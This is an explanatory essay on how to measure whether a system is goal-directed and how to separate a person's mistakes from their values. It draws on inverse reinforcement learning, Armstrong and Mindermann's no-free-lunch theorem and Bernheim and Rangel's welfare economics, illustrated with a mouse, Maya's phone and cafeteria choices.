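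The definition of "hard" must take computing time into account. A program that plays Go perfectly by trying every continuation is barely longer than the rules of the game, although nobody could run it to the end. If only length counts, perfect play is about as simple as the goal. Orseau and colleagues face a similar problem in the theoretical version of their test, because adding a short interpreter turns any description of an agent into a description of a device. They consider penalising computing time, but their test doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. The result depends on how heavily the observer penalises computing time, and the right penalty can't be determined from the system's behaviour.

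### Changing the mouse's world

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their method uses experiments on the system and its surroundings to produce a diagram showing which variables are decisions and which are utilities. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese on an icy floor, where it may slip and end up on the wrong side. The experimenter changes how slippery the floor is, or where the cheese tends to be, and sees whether the mouse behaves differently. Dennett's lectern would fail this test because it would stay where it was even if the centre of the civilised world moved to another city.

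MacDermott and colleagues object that the researcher has to label some variables in advance as mechanisms, which control how the other variables behave. The mouse counts as an agent only with these labels. But they accept that experiments could help separate a mouse's real goals from spurious ones that happen to predict its behaviour under the usual conditions. This is a considerable advantage, because a contrived goal that fits past behaviour perfectly often gives no useful forecast once the conditions change.

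Even with experiments, it is hard to tell what the mouse believes. McGregor and colleagues assume the observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs, but many interpretations usually remain. Each combines a goal with a view of the world, and the two are hard to separate, much as either his tastes or a mistake could explain Sam's spoonful of wasabi. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) use more information. They take a model of the system's internal workings and a particular decision problem, and check whether the internal states can be read as beliefs on which the system acts optimally. This can rule out some interpretations, but it still needs a decision problem to start from.

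### Are these assumptions about value?

None of these methods requires a view about which goals are worth having. The mouse that flees the cheese gets the same MEG score as the one that eats it, and a burglar who opens a safe could score as highly as a locksmith. The restrictions on goals are assumptions about how to describe behaviour, and some are also assumptions about what the agent might care about.

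The choice of variables is the clearest example of why measuring agency requires some idea of the agent's possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues note that any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score if we measure it against the agent's own actions and allow enough utility functions. They avoid this by measuring it against other variables, such as the agent's position on a grid. But if a researcher records only a mouse's position, and the mouse is looking for somewhere warm, the score may be misleadingly low. She needs to consider that mice might want warmth, though she needn't think that warmth is worth wanting.

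We can test some of these ideas by making predictions. If Alice's next basket contains red and green peppers and she takes the red ones, this supports "pick red things", while a list of her earlier choices doesn't predict which peppers she will take. Simple descriptions are useful because they often carry over to new cases, but they may not capture what she cares about, since she may be choosing what is ripe.

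Dennett's informal version is closer to a claim about value, because he tells us to attribute the desires a system *ought* to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. This is a form of the charity about values that Davidson and Lewis required of an interpreter. For prediction, though, we can replace "ought to want" with "usually wants", which we can find out by studying people.

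Using the measure to decide whom to help does involve a normative assumption. Kosoy developed her measure for a proposed AI system that would identify the person who created it and work out what that person wanted. The system would look for agents that could have prevented it from existing, but as Soto points out, these might include the person's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable. The designers would have to add criteria, such as a rough model of what a human is. The cat may score highly on agency, so the score alone can't justify serving the person instead. Soto also reports the hope that the simplest utility function will leave out the person's biases, but a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gives us reason to doubt this.

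### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because the scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that goals can always be more specific. A mouse heading for cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They also point out that the models usually treat one agent as the only decision-maker. If two mice race for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

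Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the program did no better than chance. This shows that networks can do the same task with very different weights, but it is weak evidence about larger systems, where researchers usually examine the activity of a single network while it runs.

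Their argument about specific goals is a stronger objection to identifying a goal than to detecting that one exists. All three descriptions of the mouse predict that it will go to the cheese, so we can be confident that it is after something before we know which description is right. Dennett would add that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Two researchers who choose the same variables and utility functions should get the same score for the same mouse.

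They might still disagree about which variables to choose, or even about where the mouse ends and its surroundings begin. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on choices like these, and that these choices are arbitrary. A related objection is that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that exists independently of our interests. On this view, agency is like being a weed. Whether a plant spreads quickly is a fact about the plant, but it is a weed only because gardeners don't want it there.

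This may well be true of agency, but the measurements can still be useful, just as a gardener can still predict which plants will take over the flower bed. It counts against assuming that all agents share a hidden nature, and that more capable ones must come closer to maximising a single utility function. A woman may prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and a good lawyer to a bad one, yet have no ranking between writing and law. That doesn't make her less of an agent, and a measure that describes her with a single utility function would give her a ranking she doesn't have.

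Recent tests of language models mostly start with a known goal. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, give a model a task and measure how fully it uses its abilities, which they estimate from its performance on smaller parts of the task. A model therefore scores badly for careless measurements only if it is able to take careful ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones, tests whether its behaviour holds up when the environment changes, and examines its internal representations. These tests can show how well a model pursues the goal it was given, but a low score doesn't show whether it was pursuing a different one.

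## Can an agent's mistakes be told apart from its values?

Whenever Maya's phone is available in the evening, she picks it over the book. Perhaps she wants to spend the evening on her phone, or perhaps she wants to read and is bad at getting herself to do it. We would help her differently in each case, but we can't find out which is true by measuring her agency, just as we couldn't tell from the mouse's score whether it liked cheese.

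### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a computer learns by trial and error how to earn the most reward over time. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but a reward function for teaching a robot to scramble an egg is much harder to specify. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed watching someone who can already do the task and looking for a reward function that explains their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists had independently developed nearly the same mathematics. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google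 Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

To infer rewards from actions, we need some account of how people turn what they want into what they do. The usual one is noisy rationality, on which people make mistakes at random and make worse ones less often. As in the goal-directedness score for the mouse, an action's probability is proportional to e^*V*, where *V* is its value to the person. If Maya used her phone on 24 evenings out of 30 and read on the other 6, the phone would be worth ln(24/6), or about 1.4, more to her than the book. On this account, the more often she picks the phone, the more she must want it, so we can't tell someone who makes the same mistake every night from someone who is getting what she wants.

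### Three bad explanations of Maya

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer without assuming noisy rationality. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. All the person's skill, bias and weakness of will belong to the planner. We can observe at most the policy,

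π = *p*(*R*).

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. It also rules out few planners, only those that can't produce π from any reward function.

Three pairs of planner and reward function are especially troublesome because they are easy to construct. Maya's policy is to take the phone if it is there, and otherwise the book. The table applies the three pairs to her, along with the explanation most of us might give.

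| Explanation | What Maya wants | How she chooses | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reward | Whatever she does gets 1, anything else 0 | Perfectly | Keep the phone charged |
| Empty reward | Nothing: every action gets 0 | By following her policy, whatever she wants | It makes no difference |
| Reversed reward | Whatever she does gets −1, anything else 0 | By always taking the worst option | Hide the phone, and on nights when it is away for repair, hide the book |
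| Intended | Reading most, then the phone, then television | By giving in to the phone when it is within reach | Put the phone in a drawer |

All four explanations fit every evening we have seen, and they make the same predictions about every evening to come.

### Why more evenings wouldn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Maya's whole policy, so there is nothing left to learn by watching her. The problem therefore differs from an ordinary shortage of data.

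In inverse reinforcement learning, different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. If Maya takes a bus to the library every Saturday, we can't tell whether she likes the library or the bus. If the library closed and she stayed at home, we would conclude that she had been going for the library. Rawat and Rust report a proof that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify its rewards, up to an added constant that doesn't affect its choices. They also describe a way to do without the second environment, by assuming that we already know the reward for one action in every situation. If that assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what the agent does when its circumstances change.

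The proof about two environments assumes that we know how the agent plans. If Maya keeps taking the bus after the library closes, she may like the bus, or she may be travelling out of habit. We could keep changing her circumstances, but we could still explain each new response either by what she wants or by how she errs.

Scientists live with some ambiguities like this. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory on which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour general relativity over the angels, but this doesn't matter in practice because both theories give the same predictions. With preferences, the ambiguity matters a great deal, because we want to act on the reward function and not only on the predictions. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. A machine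 might conclude that this person would prefer to drink less but can't wake up without it, and help them cut down. By similar reasoning, it might conclude that people want heroin, because they would keep wanting it if they tried it, and that they are mistaken not to try it.

### How wrong could a helper be?

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm as regret, which is the reward the person would get under the helper's best possible policy minus the reward she gets under its actual policy. They borrow Tom Everitt and colleagues' result that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

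The half comes from comparing a reward function with its negative. Let *R* be the reward function for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and measure all totals under *R*. If the person wants *R*, the helper's regret is the best total minus the total it achieves. If she wants −*R*, its regret is the total it achieves minus the worst total. The two regrets always add up to the gap between the best and worst totals, so at least one of them is at least half that gap.

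Suppose either the book is worth 1 to Maya and the phone −1, or the other way round. A helper who always hands her the book risks a regret of 2. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case, and no policy can guarantee less. Since Maya's behaviour is compatible with both reward functions, watching her doesn't improve this guarantee.

This is only a worst case. If we were 99 per cent sure that Maya would rather read, handing her the book would have an expected regret of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. That confidence is consistent with the theorem, but it can't come from her policy alone.

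### Doesn't simplicity settle it?

One referee for the 2018 NIPS conference thought that the paper's result about regret added little to Everitt's, and that its argument about simplicity was the important part. We reject the angels because they are needlessly complicated, and perhaps we can reject the bad explanations of Maya's behaviour for the same reason. The people who hoped that the simplest utility function would leave out her biases were relying on the same idea.

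Armstrong and Mindermann, like Kosoy, measure complexity by the length of the shortest program. If a planner and reward function fit Maya, applying the planner to the reward function generates her policy, so no pair that fits her can be much simpler than her policy. But a few extra lines of code turn her policy into any of the three bad explanations. The matched reward, for instance, returns 1 for an action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. The bad explanations are therefore always close to the simplest. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the intended explanation takes up a single character.

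We also can't use simplicity to determine whether the reward function has the right sign. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function, the behaviour stays the same and the program hardly gets longer. A program that maximises a number is no simpler than one that minimises it, and engineers often write goals as quantities to minimise.

Some people have suggested other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because a program with an empty reward takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three bad explanations, but it would still allow mixtures of them, such as one that gives Maya an empty reward on weekdays and a matched reward at weekends.

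Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the intended explanation is more complex than the bad ones. They give three reasons. The first is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to say how much of each price was a mistake, which is information that the policy doesn't contain. The second is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An explanation of Maya would therefore also contain information about the culture and history of whoever gave it. The third is that nobody has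 found a simple method for separating goals from biases, despite centuries of trying.

These reasons are suggestive at best. Maya's behaviour is complicated too, so the intended explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest program that generates it. If her brain contains something like goals and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program might have the same structure. The referee also found the conjecture under-supported at first, but found the reply to the reviews convincing enough to raise the paper's score. Even if the conjecture is false, we would still have to work out which part of the shortest program described what Maya wants, and whether high numbers in that part stood for outcomes she wants or outcomes she wants to avoid.

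### What the missing assumptions are about

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions about the reward function or the planner. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and infer that people must already share some of these assumptions.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) lists a few candidate assumptions: that a particular case of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects a price, is a bias; that people are at least weakly rational; and that people often don't think of actions they have never seen before. A companion post adds that red faces and shouting are signs of anger, and that sudden changes in someone's preferences tend to accompany a personal crisis.

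The assumptions about red faces and personal crises are ordinary psychology, while the one about anchoring is that a certain way of choosing is a mistake. None of them is a claim that books are better than phones. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because what Maya wants is presumably a fact about her. The theorem shows that her policy doesn't determine this fact, but other facts about her might, and we could learn those without knowing what is worth wanting.

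### A short list of possible mistakes

One reply is to guess what kinds of mistake people make, and then estimate their preferences and mistakes together. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and for giving too much weight to the present.

The second of these fits Maya well. Suppose reading gives her 1 unit of reward that evening and 5 the next day, while the phone gives her 3 that evening and nothing afterwards. If she counts any reward that isn't immediate at 30 per cent of its value, then in the evening reading is worth 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 and the phone is worth 3, so she takes the phone. In the morning both are still to come, so reading is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and the phone 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and she says she would rather read. A single reward function with a single bias explains both what she says in the morning and what she does in the evening. But we have assumed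 that the 30 per cent belongs in the planner, as a mistake. Someone else could put it in the reward function and say that Maya cares less about tomorrow. Our choice is an assumption about rationality, and we can't check it by observing her evenings.

Recent studies apply the same idea to more complicated behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a model to language models' decisions in repeated games. A low contribution could mean that the language model gives little weight to others, plans only one step ahead, or discounts the future. The number of rounds left should help separate these explanations, because a player who gives only to get something back has no reason to give in the last round. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates which objects people tend to overlook, including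 in real driving situations. A driver who passes very close to a parked car may not mind the risk or may not have seen the car. According to the study, such biases can in principle be estimated with enough data and an accurate model of how the behaviour arises. That model is a psychological assumption, and we can test parts of it in other ways, such as by tracking the driver's eyes.

Knowing someone's bias can make their preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who can walk towards one of two rewards but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person would keep away from the hole whichever reward was larger, so we would learn nothing about which one they wanted. An optimist would take the risk and head for the larger one, which would show us their preference.

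Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that some biases can't be detected by watching, even when we know how the person learns. Suppose a woman chooses between two cafés every morning. She starts with an uncertain estimate of how often each makes good coffee, and updates it according to whether she enjoys each cup. To choose, she draws a random guess from each estimate and goes to the café with the higher guess. The cafés make good coffee 80 and 40 per cent of the time, but she enjoys only half the good cups and none of the bad ones, so she enjoys 40 and 20 per cent of their cups. Another customer enjoys every good cup, but lives in a town where the cafés make good coffee only 40 and 20 per cent of the time. If both customers start with the same estimates, they are equally likely to make any given sequence of visits. Someone who sees only their visits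 can do no better than guess which one has the bias.

Confirmation bias is easier to expose if we can intervene, and whether we could detect it just by watching is still an open question. A customer with this bias discounts bad cups at a café she already believes is good. Biechy and colleagues show that if the café serves her only bad coffee for long enough, an unbiased customer will almost certainly leave, while a biased one who started out confident enough will almost certainly stay. The test wouldn't expose the woman who enjoys only half the good cups, because she dislikes the bad ones as much as anyone else. It also depends on knowing that the customer comes for the coffee. If she comes to see the barista, she will keep coming however bad the coffee gets, and we will wrongly conclude she is biased.

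### Practising on known goals

If we knew what someone wanted in one task, we could learn how they make mistakes there and apply that to other tasks. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues ask whether we can learn people's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two ways of doing this. One trains a model of the planner on examples where the goals are known. The other starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. They call this approach promising, but starting near rationality already assumes something about how rational people are.

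In professional tennis, we almost know the players' goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study that scores a game as 1 for the server if he wins and 0 if he loses, and uses these values to infer what servers believe about where to aim. This is a safe assumption about what most players value. But if someone had bribed a server to lose, researchers using this method would attribute strange beliefs to him about which serves work.

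To apply the results elsewhere, we also have to assume that people make the same mistakes in different tasks. If Maya often grabs a piece in chess without looking ahead, it is somewhat more likely that she also picks up her phone without thinking about tomorrow. But she might be careless at chess because she doesn't care about it. We could check whether people who are impulsive in one task with a known goal are also impulsive in another such task. We can't run the same check on Maya's evenings, because we are still trying to find out what her goal is there.

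### Looking inside

A policy is only a record of inputs and outputs, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning more from the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been playing very confidently, but she decides to call. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by losing a big hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites.

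If we could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. We would then conclude that she wants the money. If the program instead estimated her chance from Bob's behaviour and called when that chance was below a half, we would conclude that she wants Bob.

This works only if the label "chance of winning" is accurate, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. The companion post shows that, without labels, the part we took for beliefs could be preferences, and vice versa. We could even call almost the whole program the "action selector" and leave the other parts with nothing to do, which is the empty-reward explanation again. To rule this out, we have to say what preferences are like, for example that they change more slowly than beliefs. A commenter wonders whether any part of the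 program has to correspond to preferences at all, since "preferences" may just be a way for observers to interpret it.

Even so, looking inside seems more useful than this suggests. If some part of Alice's brain tracked the strength of her hand over thousands of deals, whether or not Bob was at the table, it would be perverse to call it her feelings for him. We would be assuming that what a state represents depends on what it tracks, which is a claim about minds and not about what is worth wanting. Maya's case is harder. Suppose a scan showed that two systems in her brain motivate her, one that responds to the glow of the phone and another that plans ahead and favours the book. We couldn't conclude from the scan alone that only the second counts as what she wants. We would also need a view about which kinds of motivation are mistakes.

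Evolution might help us guess how people plan. Some apparent biases may be good ways to save mental effort in the conditions our ancestors faced. But to infer what people want from evolution, we would have to assume that their goals roughly match what evolution selects for, and Armstrong and Mindermann rightly say that this is false. The assumption would lead us to treat a couple's use of contraception as a failed attempt to have as many children as possible. A weaker assumption is that evolved creatures tend to want food and company, but we know this because we have already interpreted the behaviour of many of them.

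### Taking Maya's word for it

Asking Maya what she wants doesn't settle whether her evenings on the phone are a mistake, because speech is also behaviour. She says every morning that she would rather read, and most of us would take this as good evidence that the phone is a lapse. But a perfectly rational Maya might say the same thing if she wanted to spend every evening on her phone and also wanted people to think of her as a reader. We allow for such motives when a dishonest politician speaks, but only because we already know something about politicians.

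Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might be enough to let an algorithm learn from everything people have written about themselves, including novels and psychology papers. In the optimistic scenario, the algorithm uses the examples to learn to tell sincere statements from lies and exaggerations, and can then learn the rest by reading. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled in the brain for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong thinks anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste. Paying more for chocolate after thinking of a high number is not so different from paying more because of the wrapper.

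Since 2020, language models have learned to discuss biases and preferences much as people do, which counts in favour of the optimistic scenario. But they learned this from writing in which people often call one another foolish, weak or wise. Learning from such writing is a practical way to get normative assumptions from other people, which the theorem does not rule out.

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If Maya's beliefs and preferences stay the same from morning to evening, any difference between what she approves of and what she does must come from bias in one or the other. This could reduce how many examples we have to label, though Martin accepts that we would still need some. The comparison shows that Maya is biased, but not whether the bias affects what she does in the evening, when the phone is in front of her,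 or what she approves of in the morning, when she is imagining a more admirable version of herself.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong later tried to build the missing assumptions into a method. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes this method as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which an AI system does most of the inferring but people have to supply the right assumptions.

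Armstrong starts with the comparisons people make in their heads, such as "I wish I were rich" or "I'd better not walk down that alley". Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, and is weighted by how strongly the person feels about it. Since nobody has thought about everything, the method also includes the comparisons a person would make if asked a short, non-leading question. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these can raise or lower the weights of the others. Adding up the results gives a utility function.

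Suppose Maya's evening preference for the phone has a weight of 3 and her morning preference for the book has a weight of 2. Added together, they favour the phone. But she also wants to be someone who isn't ruled by her phone. If this desire halves the weight of the evening preference to 1.5, the total favours the book.

The method can reach an answer because it uses mental states as well as behaviour, and because Armstrong chose to count these particular states as preferences, which he acknowledges is a normative assumption. It is a psychological fact that people make such comparisons, and how strongly they feel about them is also, up to a point, a matter of psychology. But we could not discover in Maya's head that a wish about her wishes should halve the weight of another preference, rather than cut it by a tenth, unless she had a view about that too.

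Armstrong and Mindermann's own evidence also counts against relying too much on people's judgements of themselves. People's answers about their values change with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. Asking only short, neutral questions reduces this problem, but someone has to decide which questions are neutral. Charlie Steiner's idea of modelling people as they want to be modelled has the same difficulty, as does some economists' attempt to recover purified preferences from inconsistent choices.

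Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than a perfect one, and hopes that all reasonable ways of combining the weights will avoid disaster. That is plausible for preferences that nearly everyone holds strongly, such as not wanting to be killed. It is less helpful for Maya, because a small change in the weights can switch the answer from the book to the phone.

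## Can inconsistent choices show what is good for a person?

Economists who judge policies would rather not decide how much each of a person's wishes should count. In standard welfare economics, one option is better for a person than another if she would choose it. If a commuter would pay £2 to take a new bus instead of driving, the bus makes him better off by this standard, and economists don't need to know why he prefers it. This replaces a hard question about welfare with an easier one about behaviour. It makes the normative assumption that people choose what is good for them, though it leaves each person to decide what that is.

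The method also needs people to choose consistently, and they often don't. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked at what price they would sell it. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 among the students choosing and $7.12 among those selling. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that the difference seems irrational, but point out that this doesn't tell us which value is irrational. They also describe a study in which workers ordered a free snack a week in advance. More of them chose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they ordered in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than if they ordered after lunch.

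### Never chosen when the other is available

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to keep choice as the guide to welfare without assuming that it is consistent. They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect what the person chooses but that an adviser doesn't count when judging how good the options are. Examples are the time of the choice, the order of a list, or a number that the person has just seen. They then define the unambiguous choice relation:

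*x* ranks above *y* if, in every situation where both are available, she does not choose *y*.

This gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference when choices are consistent, but leaves some options unranked when they aren't. If one person valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, we could conclude that the mug is better for her than $3 and that $8 is better for her than the mug, but not whether the mug is better for her than $5.

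The relation has no cycles. Suppose *x* ranked above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*, and the person were offered all three. She couldn't choose *y* with *x* available, *z* with *y* available, or *x* with *z* available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that she chooses something from every finite set of options, so this can't happen.

The proof applies even to Maurice, who prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. Suppose that when he can do any of the three, he goes to Rome. He then never chooses mountaineering when he could go to Rome, or home when he could go mountaineering, so Rome ranks above mountaineering and mountaineering above home. Home and Rome are unranked, because he chooses home from the pair and Rome from the three. The relation is therefore not transitive, but it still identifies Rome as the best of the three. An adviser who knew only his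 choices between pairs, and couldn't predict what he would choose from all three, would be left with the original cycle.

Bernheim and Rangel also claim that their unambiguous choice relation never overrules a choice. A ranking overrules a choice if it puts *y* above *x* when the person sometimes chooses *x* with *y* available, because it then implies that she could have done better. A ranking that never overrules a choice can put *y* above *x* only if she never chooses *x* when *y* is available, and in that case the unambiguous choice relation already puts *y* above *x*. So no ranking that respects all her choices can rank a pair of options that theirs leaves unranked.

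### Maya's mornings and evenings

So far, Maya has only stated her morning ranking. Suppose she buys a box with a timer, which lets her decide in the morning what she will do that evening, and makes the following choices.

| Options | Her choice in the morning | Her choice in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Book, phone, television | Book | Phone |
| Book, phone | Book | Phone |
| Book, television | Book | Book |
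| Phone, television | Phone | Phone |

If the time of choosing is an ancillary condition, the book and the phone both rank above television, but neither ranks above the other. We would get the same result by treating Morning Maya and Evening Maya as two people and accepting only the rankings they agreed on, though the method doesn't assume that there really are two Mayas. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the two results match whenever a person's choices under each ancillary condition maximise some utility function and she could face any set of options under any of the conditions.

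An adviser planning Maya's evening can therefore conclude, without any view about television, that it shouldn't replace either the book or the phone. This conclusion could still be wrong if she avoids television only because she mistakenly thinks the set is broken.

Bernheim and Rangel don't include the time of choosing in their description of an option, so they treat a book chosen in the morning and a book chosen in the evening as the same option. Someone might object that these are different options, like Maurice's two ways of staying at home. Bernheim and Rangel reply that Maya's choices would then be no guide to what others should choose for her. Somebody choosing between a red car and a green car for Maya can ask which one she would pick, because the colours are the same whoever chooses, but nobody else can give her "a book chosen by Maya in the morning". Bernheim and Rangel accept that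 other analysts may make a different decision about what to include in an option.

This conveniently stops options multiplying, but it can discard useful information. Sen's guest leaves the last apple because taking it would be rude. If her host hands it to her, she isn't being rude, so on this test the rudeness belongs to the act of choosing and not to the apple. Her choice to take nothing when the bowl holds one apple then conflicts with her choice to take an apple when it holds two, so the test leaves having an apple and having nothing unranked. But a host who knew why she held back could give her the apple.

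### Which choices should count?

To rank the book and the phone, we have to discard some of Maya's choices. If we discard her evening choices, the book is better for her, and if we discard her morning choices, the phone is. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to do this. But the promise never to overrule a choice applies only to the choices that remain, so an adviser who discards her evening choices can overrule Maya every night without breaking it.

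One argument for discarding Maya's evening choices is that having the phone within reach weakens her self-control. But someone could equally argue for discarding her morning choices, because she can appreciate the phone properly only while using it, and at breakfast she takes too intellectual a view of her evenings. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", as we would expect from the theorem about planners and rewards.

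More information about how Maya chooses would only partly show what is good for her. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* describes the view that only choices people make after rational deliberation are reliable guides to their welfare. If being close to a snack makes people impulsive and distance helps them to think, then on this view choosing the apple is a more reliable guide than choosing the Mars bar. We could test whether Maya deliberates more at breakfast, but that wouldn't show that her deliberate choices are better for her. People sometimes talk themselves out of things they would have enjoyed.

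Bernheim later proposed a criterion for mistakes that relies less on such premises. A choice is mistaken if it conflicts with the information available to the person and she would have chosen differently had she understood her options correctly. In his example, Norma looks into two boxes and then forgets what is in one of them. She picks the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It actually contains pears, and she would have preferred the apples in the red box. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found many mistakes like Norma's, about what the options contain, but none in people's preferences among the contents. If Norma knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, someone who thinks she should prefer pears just disagrees with her.

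Suppose Maya picks up her phone expecting to use it for ten minutes, although she has used it for two hours every night this month. If she would have read her book had she expected two hours, her choice was a mistake, and once we exclude it, the book counts as better for her. If she knows about the two hours and picks up the phone anyway, both her morning and evening choices count, and Bernheim would leave open which option is better for her. He is suspicious of economists who always side with the more patient choice, and wonders whether they are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them. He makes an exception for drug addiction, where he thinks there is separate evidence of a problem.

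This seems the best of the available criteria, because applying it is mostly a factual matter. We have to find out what Maya expected and what she would have done had she expected something else. It still makes the normative assumption that a false belief discredits a choice but a strong temptation does not. It is also harder to apply when people know a fact but don't think about it. Most people who drink know that alcohol is bad for them, and it isn't clear which of them would count as misunderstanding their options.

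### Purified preferences

Many behavioural economists want an answer even when no false belief is involved. They try to reconstruct a person's purified preferences, the ones she would have acted on if errors of reasoning hadn't affected her. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, say they want to make people better off as those people themselves judge it. They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Requiring complete information brings these preferences close to idealised ones. In their best-known example, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The director has to put something at the front, so she might as well choose what the customers would want if they were thinking clearly.

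Other economists specify how the errors work so that they can reverse them. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant assume that a person has underlying preferences that reflect his welfare, and that irrelevant details systematically distort them. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient based on the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They would use the answers to estimate how the patient weighs probabilities and losses, then replace those weights with the ones that expected utility theory requires.

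Infante and colleagues test this method on a well-known puzzle, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one is

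0.11 × *u*($500,000) − 0.10 × *u*($2.5 million)

in both cases. So according to expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the safer option in one case should prefer it in the other.

This is probably because the step from 99 to 100 per cent feels bigger than the step from 10 to 11 per cent. Bleichrodt and his colleagues would treat this as an error and make the steps equal. But the people making these choices have just read the probabilities, and would repeat them correctly if we asked. Choosing as if they had false beliefs is different from having them. Infante and colleagues don't mind if a doctor adjusts a patient's answers to fit a model, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

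### Joe in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues object mainly that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, correcting the shell's faults would reveal the inner agent's consistent preferences. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

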